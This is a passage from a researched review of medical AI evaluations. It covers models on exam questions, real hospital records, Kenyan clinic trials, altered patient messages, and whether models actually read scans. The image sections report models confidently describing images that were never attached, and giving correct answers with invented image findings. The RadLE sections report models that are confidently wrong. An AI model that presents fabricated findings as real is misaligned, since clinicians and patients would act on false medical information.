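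Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the marking, in which another language model compared each answer with the official one. In the bladder infection example, a model might suggest trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which a doctor would accept but which doesn't match the official answer. The two MedGemma models had the largest losses, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on answer options. That conclusion is shaky because both models' multiple-choice scores were well above those their developers reported, which may have exaggerated the drop.

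## Do language models work on hospital records and patients' own descriptions?

Newer language models have done fairly well with real patients when a clinician checked their output. In the best-known study of hospital records, older open models diagnosed emergency patients 16 to 25 percentage points less accurately than doctors, and reordering the test results changed the models' accuracy. In 2025, a system built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the final diagnosis for 90% of patients at a Boston clinic. In Kenyan clinics, GPT-4o improved the diagnoses and plans that clinicians wrote down, but a randomized trial found no clear improvement in patients' health.

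### How a record differs from an exam question

An exam such as MedQA might describe an invented patient like this:

*A 31-year-old man has had abdominal pain for 18 hours. It began around the navel and moved to the lower right side. His temperature is 38.1 °C, his lower right abdomen is tender and his white cell count is high. What is the most likely diagnosis: appendicitis, kidney stones, a stomach ulcer or irritable bowel syndrome?*

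The answer is appendicitis. The same patient's hospital record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triage note | 31M abd pain since yest, vomited x2, denies fever. PMH: see old notes |
| Doctor's note | 31M c/o RLQ pain x2d, periumb onset. T 38.1. TTP RLQ. ?renal colic, hx stones 2019 |
| Laboratory results (normal range) | Na 139 (135–145), K 4.1 (3.5–5.0), creatinine 0.9 (0.6–1.2), Hb 14.8 (13.5–17.5), WBC 15.0 (4.0–11.0), platelets 240 (150–400) |
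| Imaging | None ordered |

"RLQ" is the right lower quadrant of the abdomen, and "TTP" means tender to palpation (painful when pressed). The two notes repeat some facts and conflict on others. The pain began either yesterday or two days ago, and the patient "denies fever" but has a temperature of 38.1 °C. The high white cell count (WBC) is one of six numbers, and the old kidney stones are a distraction. There are no answer options, and nobody has ordered a scan yet.

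The missing scan matters because choosing tests is part of a doctor's job. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that a doctor at a first visit has to ask for the history and order useful tests while avoiding pointless ones, whereas an exam question usually supplies the results. Records also differ between hospitals. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* tested language models on 52 cases from one institution and warns that other institutions may use different templates, abbreviations and shorthand.

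### Abdominal pain in 2,400 real patients

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built from the records of 2,400 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. All had abdominal pain and one of four diagnoses: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The researchers removed the diagnosis from the text and kept only the findings from each radiology report, since the conclusions often named the disease.

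In the main version of the test, the model first received only the history of the current illness. It could then request a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans, and software returned the results from the record. The model could keep making requests until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In an easier version, it received all the relevant information at once.

The researchers tested five open models, all based on Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM were general models, and Clinical Camel and Meditron were medical ones. The rules for using the patient data prohibited sending it to companies such as OpenAI or Google, so the study did not include GPT-4.

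Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information. Three trainee doctors in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis, the easiest of the four diseases, but did much worse on cholecystitis and diverticulitis. The medical models were not significantly better than the general ones. Meditron often answered "gallstones" for patients with cholecystitis, without mentioning the inflammation.

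The table shows results for the three general models. Only these continued to the main version, because the medical models couldn't follow its instructions.

| | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all information supplied | 58.8% | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Accuracy when the model requests information | 45.5% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Low laboratory values recognized as low | 26.5% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
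| High laboratory values recognized as high | 50.1% | 77.2% | 24.1% |
| Largest change from reordering the information | 18.0 points | 7.9 points | 5.4 points |

Each model lost 11 to 13 points when it had to request the information itself. Some of this loss reflects poor medical judgement. WizardLM, for example, asked for a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although all the guidelines recommend one. But the models also made a formatting error in their requests once every two to four patients, so some of the loss may come from trouble using the software rather than from choosing the wrong tests. The doctors were not tested on this version, so how much they would have lost is unknown.

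The laboratory results are the most worrying. The models were given each value with its normal range and only had to classify it as low, normal or high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but Llama 2 Chat did worse than that on low values, as WizardLM did on high ones.

Hager and colleagues tested every possible order of the physical examination, laboratory results and scans. The table shows each model's widest range for any one disease, and the typical effect was smaller. The best order depended on the disease, so a doctor would have to guess the diagnosis before knowing how to present the case to the model.

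Extra information could also lower accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the history and laboratory results, and on cholecystitis by 18.5 points when it received only the history and radiology reports. Deleting all the normal laboratory values generally raised accuracy, which suggests that the models were poor at picking out the important ones. Even asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

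### Newer models on clinical cases

Companies have replaced all these models, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current ones perform. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, compares Hager's results with studies in which newer models produced better lists of possible diagnoses, and concludes that models have neither simply failed nor equaled doctors. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, which used data from a single hospital, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 maintained high diagnostic accuracy, while GPT-4o's performance was moderate.

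Language models still seem to have difficulty gathering information from patients. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees beat the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 points on five objective measures, and the experts beat it by 37.

Subjective ratings in the same study were more favourable to the models. The best models scored 3.14 for diagnostic rigour against the experts' 2.54, and 3.48 for appropriate treatment against 2.96. The experts scored higher for interviewing, at 4.25 against 3.72. A model can evidently write a thorough assessment after a mediocre interview, and that assessment may impress a rater even if the model never asked about an important symptom.

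### Billing codes

Hospitals also must give each diagnosis and procedure a standard code for billing. For example, acute appendicitis without further details is K35.80 in ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes. A wrong character can produce the code for another condition or a code that doesn't exist.

Soroush and colleagues (2024) at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave four language models the official descriptions of diagnosis and procedure codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 was the most accurate. It gave exactly the right code for 45.9% of descriptions in ICD-9-CM (an older set of diagnosis codes), 33.9% in ICD-10-CM and 49.8% in CPT, which covers procedures. Even if codes with an equivalent meaning count as correct, it was right less than half the time on ICD-10-CM.

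The test measured whether GPT-4 had memorized thousands of codes, which ordinary software can look up without error from their official descriptions. It included no patient records, so the results don't show how well GPT-4 reads them. Real coding requires finding the diagnosis in the patient's notes, but the coder can search the official list instead of relying on memory. A useful test would give a model the notes and a searchable list, then compare its codes with those of professional coders.

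Hospitals are already using newer models for other work with records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital based on the open model Qwen3-235B. It searches the patient's record and other documents for relevant passages before it answers. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documentation. Frequent use shows that staff find the assistant convenient, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant's summaries leave out or invent facts. Users also gave less feedback after the pilot ended, so the hospital can't rely on them to report such errors.

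### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice, and a red mark opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes every decision. Penda did not fine-tune the model, but its prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of each type of alert.

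Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits after Penda had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits. From these two figures, the diagnostic error rate without the tool must have been:

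1 / (18.1 × 0.16) = 0.35

The tool therefore lowered it from about 35% to 29%. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 57% to 49%.

The study also provides a rough measure of how well GPT-4o interpreted real notes. Physicians judged that there was a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the model's last response about the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow, and 20.5% where it was green, meaning the model had accepted the diagnosis. The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% for each colour.

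OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. The officers with the tool also received coaching and were told how often they ignored red alerts. In the first month, before the coaching and feedback began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant. The later results measure the combined effect of the tool, coaching and feedback.

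Better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

In a later, stricter trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

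The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group but only 401 to the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial neither shows a benefit nor rules one out. Failures were so rare in both groups that even a useful tool could not have reduced their number by much.

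Habits from the earlier study may also have hidden part of the effect. The trial began four days after the period covered by that study, in which officers with the tool had learned to avoid triggering red alerts. Any of them who joined the control group may have kept those habits.

Experts again rated the AI group's notes more highly. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, but the trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Part of the improvement may therefore be in clinicians' notes rather than in the care they gave.

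Individual patients may still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer said that without the tool she would have missed an unusual sound in a baby's heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The trial also measured the model's errors separately from its users' errors. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases, a problem that a more accurate model would not have done much to fix.

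### Typos, tone and extra spaces in patients' messages

Patients write differently from doctors. They make spelling mistakes, exaggerate, apologize and type in capitals. None of this should change the medical advice they receive if the facts are the same.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with 61 questions from cancer patients, based on case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes to each message and gave all the versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They then extracted from the responses whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should have a test or other resource.

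The table shows the results for the first question, averaged over the four models, along with an invented message about a rash. The third column shows how often the advice changed, and the last shows how often a model switched to recommending home care for a patient who needed more than that. All figures are percentage points above the variation the researchers found when they reran the original messages.

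| Change | Example | Advice changed | Wrong switch to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I'm a man of 31. I've had a rash on my arm for a week." | – | – |
| Colourful language | "Ugh, this ridiculous rash has ruined my whole week!" | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | "I think I might possibly have some sort of rash." | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | "I'm a woman of 31." | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | "I'm 31." | 7.4 | 3.3 |
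| Typos | "I've had a rahs on my amr." | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | "I've had a rash on my arm for a week!!" | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | "I've  had a   rash on my arm." | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | "i'm a man of 31." | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | "I'VE HAD A RASH ON MY ARM." | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The results for spaces, capitals and typos are the most convincing, because these changes followed simple rules and left the medical content the same. Llama-3-8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, rewrote the messages in colourful or uncertain language and may have altered their meaning. "I might possibly have some sort of rash" describes a less certain symptom than "I've had a rash", so a change in advice is not always a mistake. Llama-3-8B also extracted the answers from every response, which may have introduced errors, although the researchers checked its output by hand.

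Some advice on these messages got worse and some got better, so overall accuracy did not fall and did not show the problem. Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. The study had excluded conditions in which the patient's sex matters medically.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the models on 1,333 exam-style cases, either as written or as conversations with a simulated patient. Here the changes did lower diagnostic accuracy, by about 7 points. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the written cases and by 7.6 points in conversations of several turns, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

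All four models are now old, and the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

### When members of the public use a chatbot

Even a model that gives consistent advice can fail to help an ordinary user. In a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, language models did well on medical scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but members of the public did not do well when they used the models.

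The model's errors explain only part of this gap. Suppose a model names the right condition in 90 of 100 cases when given the full written descriptions. When people describe the same cases in their own words, it names the right condition in 65, and only 40 of the users then choose it. The gap between the model alone and the people using it is 50 cases, and in 25 of those the model named the right condition but the user didn't choose it.

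In 25 of those cases, the model never gave the right answer. Some users will have left out an important symptom, but a medical chatbot should ask about it, as a doctor would. Others may have given the model the facts in wording it handled badly, as in the tests with typos and capitals. Both are largely failures of the model. In the other 25 cases, the user saw the right answer and didn't choose it. That is partly a failure of the model if it listed the right answer among several wrong ones, but not if its advice was clear.

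A chatbot that asks better questions might close some of the gap. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system, Google's AMIE, with 100 real patients in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, uses the list to choose its next question, and summarizes the case so the patient can correct it. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment.

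AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first three suggestions included it for 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

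The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks, because they received AMIE's transcript and list before seeing the patient. This could have improved their own lists, and could also have influenced the final diagnosis in the patient's record, which the researchers used as the correct answer. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, clinicians were able to review the transcript beforehand in 44 cases. Comparing those cases with the rest would show whether this made a difference.

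The patients were also easier to help than the general public. The study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints, pregnant patients and people whose main language wasn't English, and it required participants to use a computer rather than a phone.

A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but if 3% of chats were dangerous enough to stop, 100 chats would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). TechTarget reports that the published analysis of 98 patients includes one case in which AMIE made something up and five in which the supervising physician had to clarify medical information.

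People who use a chatbot at home have no such supervisor. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can underestimate the urgency of a problem and that patients can't always tell good medical advice from bad. Every patient in their study had an appointment with a clinician within days. But in a March 2026 survey by KFF, a health research organization, 42% of people who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional, according to TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026).

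## Do GPT-type models read a scan or guess from the text?

GPT-type models both read the scan and guess from the text, and an ordinary test score doesn't show how much they do of each. On one set of medical image questions, GPT-5 scored 87% with the images and 83% without them. On questions that clinicians had chosen because the image is essential, it scored 66% with the image and 38% without, so it does get information from images. In 2025, it scored 30% on difficult scans given with no patient history or answer options, while radiologists scored 83%. Newer models have closed much of that gap.

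### How an image becomes tokens

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, needs the image in the same form. In a typical open model, software shrinks the image to a fixed size and divides it into small squares. An image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as text tokens. The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time.

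Small details can disappear when an image is shrunk to fit the model's encoder. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, divided into squares of 14 by 14, gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. When a chest X-ray 2,500 pixels wide is reduced to this size, a spot 20 pixels across shrinks to less than three pixels before it reaches the encoder. Many newer models reduce this loss by processing large images in several pieces.

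The encoder may lose further detail because of how it was trained. Many encoders, including CLIP, learned to match images to captions. Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *MediConfusion*, point out that this task is easy when the images in a training batch are very different from each other. An encoder can match a brain scan and a knee X-ray to the right captions without representing subtle details in either.

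Nothing in this design forces the model to use the image tokens, and the question may be enough. An invented example:

*A 68-year-old lifelong smoker has lost weight and is coughing up blood. What does the chest X-ray show: a lung mass, a broken rib, a swallowed coin or a normal chest?*

A lung mass is the best guess without the X-ray. Other clues are less obvious. The question "Which lung contains the nodule?" reveals that there is a nodule, and some answers are more common than others. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, suspect that models learn to rely on such clues because training rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, but they didn't test this directly.

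### Removing the image

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the images. Suppose a model scores 60% with the text alone and 65% with the text and image. The image adds only 5 points, and the text alone is enough for 92% (60/65) of the model's score. On a 100-question test, adding the images would reduce the number of wrong answers from 40 to 35.

The model may still have read the other 60 scans correctly, just as a radiologist with a good guess about the smoker would still look at the X-ray. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, the output alone doesn't show whether a model guessed when it had the image. Removing images therefore tests how much a benchmark requires reading them, and gives only indirect evidence of how much the model reads them.

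In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this check on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question pairs a short text with one or more images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, many of which consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each cell gives accuracy with images, then without.

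| Model | JAMA, 1,141 questions | NEJM, 743 questions | NEJM, 175 with essential images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

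The JAMA scores are very weak evidence of how well models read images. The 175 questions are more informative, but even without the image, most models beat the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o was the exception because it often refused to answer without the image. Refusing is the right response to a missing scan, but it means that GPT-4o's drop in accuracy doesn't measure how well it reads images.

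Gu and colleagues then changed the wrong options to find out where the correct guesses came from. When they replaced all four with options from other questions, GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly chance. Evidently the original options had helped GPT-5 guess, and the short question alone had not given the answer away. Either GPT-5 had seen the same set of options in training, or the way people write wrong options leaves clues. For example, if a question offers "bacterial pneumonia", "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial meningitis", only the first shares a word with both of the others.

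With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. Including the image therefore improved accuracy on the altered questions by about 71 points. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 reads images at least roughly. It isn't evidence of fine diagnostic skill, since a model can reject "hip fracture" just by recognizing that the image is a photograph of a rash.

### How much newer models gain from images

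Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The paper also claims that the models' text-only scores were always larger than the gains from adding images. Its counts of correct text-only answers contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions).

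| Model | MicroVQA, text only | MicroVQA, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, text only | MedXpertQA-MM, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

Images added 37 and 40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's scores, about twice as much as they added for the other two models. The text-only scores may be a little high because the prompts named the benchmark. In a separate test, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned something about these question sets.

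The researchers then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without images. Only 23% of MicroVQA and 26% of MedXpertQA-MM remained. That doesn't mean that three quarters of the questions were flawed. With five options, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate almost half of any benchmark:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, compared with 61.5% on the full set. The selection lowers this score, because a model that repeats its text-only answers will get all these questions wrong. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, the three models scored 39–52% with images, which is hard to explain unless they used the images.

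The most extreme text-only result comes from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the large vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result discredits ReXVQA as a test of X-ray reading. It is weaker evidence about the large models, which hadn't received the same training on the benchmark's patterns.

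### Findings from images that don't exist

A missing image is also a practical hazard, because an upload can fail without anyone noticing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models described the nonexistent image without expressing any doubt in more than 60% of cases, on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

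The invented details were specific. GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked to name the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal results when asked 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image. Common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. Ordinary chat apps described nonexistent images less often than the APIs used in the study, but at similar rates once the prompt mentioned an attachment.

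GPT-5.1 also answered benchmark questions less accurately when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Researchers often use that kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may have missed some.

### Correct answers with wrong descriptions

A fluent description is therefore poor evidence that a model has read the image. Even with the image attached, the description can be wrong when the answer is right. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used GPT model that accepts images, on 207 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge, an online quiz. The prompt asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason towards an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and checked GPT-4V's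 explanations.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up, which was not significantly lower, and 95.2% when they could consult other sources. But 27.2% of GPT-4V's correct answers (about 46 of 169) included a flawed description of the image. Errors in medical knowledge (8.9%) and reasoning (12.4%) were less common.

These flaws vary in seriousness. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a rare form of syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. Physicians agreed only moderately on which descriptions were flawed, and nobody checked the physicians' own descriptions for comparison. A wrong description doesn't prove that the model guessed from the text, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

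Accuracy also depends on the test set-up. GPT-4o, a later model, scored only 66.9% on Gu's larger set of NEJM questions, where the prompt asked for just the answer.

### Changing the image but not the question

A model that relies on the text will give the same answer when only the image changes. Gu and colleagues tested for this with 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct.

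| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-5 revised some of its answers when the image changed, so Gu and colleagues are only partly right to interpret the drops as a failure to revise. If GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated the 83.3% of its answers that were originally correct, all of them now wrong, and scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so it must have switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions, or 14 of the 40. The rest of the drop could come from reliance on the text, memorized questions or, as Gu and colleagues concede, replacement images that were harder to interpret.

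Sepehri and colleagues built a larger test on the same principle. They searched a collection of radiology images for pairs that look clearly different but that BiomedCLIP, a medical image encoder, represents almost identically. They used a second encoder, trained on images alone, to confirm that the two images differed. GPT-4 then wrote a question for each pair with two answer options, one correct for the first image and the other for the second. A radiologist revised the questions and discarded the poor ones, leaving 352 questions in 176 pairs.

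A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would score 25%, and always giving the same answer to both images would score 0%.

| Model | Both answers correct | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 67.1% |
| o1 | 21.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.5% | 84.1% |

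The paper's abstract states that every model did worse than random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better than chance. A model can score below 25% and still get some information from the images. GPT-4o mostly failed to tell the two images in a pair apart, but in the 44 pairs where its answers differed, it got 33 right, compared with about 22 expected from random switching.

Three models with medical training, LLaVA-Med, RadFM and Med-Flamingo, got at most 5.7% of the pairs right, although their training data had included these images and captions. Because all the models are now old and the pairs are deliberately difficult, the scores don't show how often a current model would confuse two ordinary scans.

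### Difficult scans without history or options

Exam-style questions can make models look nearly as good as radiologists. Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models on the exam and improved considerably on results from June 2024. Both models did far worse without answer options or a patient history.

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each with one X-ray, CT or MRI image that was enough for a diagnosis. They kept the cases private so that models couldn't train on them. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

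| Group or model | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

More reasoning hardly helped. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, which took six times as long. Its written reasoning contained several kinds of error. In one case, it missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder), described cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another, it listed abnormalities on a chest X-ray but concluded that it was normal.

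The same group reported a large improvement two months later in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). On the same 50 cases, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees is less certain. The original paper gives the trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would average about 56% over the 50 cases, not 45%. If the higher figure is right, the model roughly equaled the trainees, but either way it scored well below the radiologists.

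The group's next version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model recognizes when it might be wrong. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

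Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but lost points for confident mistakes. Open models and models with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The best models seem to trail radiologists less in accuracy than in leaving the right cases to a radiologist. The Decoder gives no accuracy percentages, and the group has yet to publish the full study.

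### When text clues are legitimate

Radiologists normally know why another doctor ordered the scan, and a good history makes some diagnoses much more likely than others. A model that uses the smoker's weight loss is doing what a doctor would do. Datta and colleagues concede that single images without a history may not reflect real diagnosis, so RadLE may underestimate how useful a model would be with a full referral. The high text-only scores on JAMA may also partly reflect sound medical reasoning. None of these studies tested doctors on the text alone, and doctors might also have done well.

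This defence applies only to clues that exist in a clinic. Referrals don't include multiple-choice options, so the habits that Qwen2.5-3B learned from ReXVQA would be useless there. GPT-5's text-only advantage on the 175 NEJM questions disappeared when the wrong options changed, so that part of its score wouldn't carry over to patients either.

Even a genuine history can't replace the scan. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with a cough and fever have pneumonia. A model that reports pneumonia for every patient, without using the X-rays, is right 70% of the time, but it is wrong about all 30 patients whose X-rays should have changed the diagnosis. The doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows about the cough and fever, and may mistake the report for independent confirmation when it is based only on those symptoms.

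A fair test would therefore give the model the history a radiologist would have and include enough patients whose scans contradict that history. Gu's test with swapped images comes closest, but it covers only 40 quiz questions and no real referrals.

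## Does training on medical images remove the loss?

Training on medical images removes much of the loss on the types of scan included in the training, but less of the loss at a new hospital. In one study, two segmentation models trained only on CT had Dice scores of about 24% on a set of abdominal MRI scans, while a model trained on both CT and MRI scored 90%. The hospital a tissue slide came from can still be identified from a pathology model's features, and some models trained on mammograms did worse on outside datasets than a model trained on photographs.

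### MedSAM and SAM-Med2D

Medical SAM3, a fine-tuned version of SAM 3 that is far more accurate with text prompts, had several predecessors. MedSAM is the original SAM fine-tuned on a large collection of medical images from several modalities. SAM-Med2D is similar but also has adapters, small trainable modules added to SAM's image encoder. Both models process 2D images.

MedSAM did worse than the general models on ultrasound. *Sam2Rad* (Wahd, Felfeliyan and colleagues, 2024) compared MedSAM with several versions of SAM and SAM 2 on images of the hip, wrist and shoulder, without fine-tuning any of them. Each model received a box drawn from the true outline. The table shows Dice scores for MedSAM and for the best version of the other two.

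| Model | Hip | Wrist | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 14.5% | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| SAM | 76.7% | 59.3% | 22.2% |
| SAM 2 | 78.2% | 63.5% | 25.3% |

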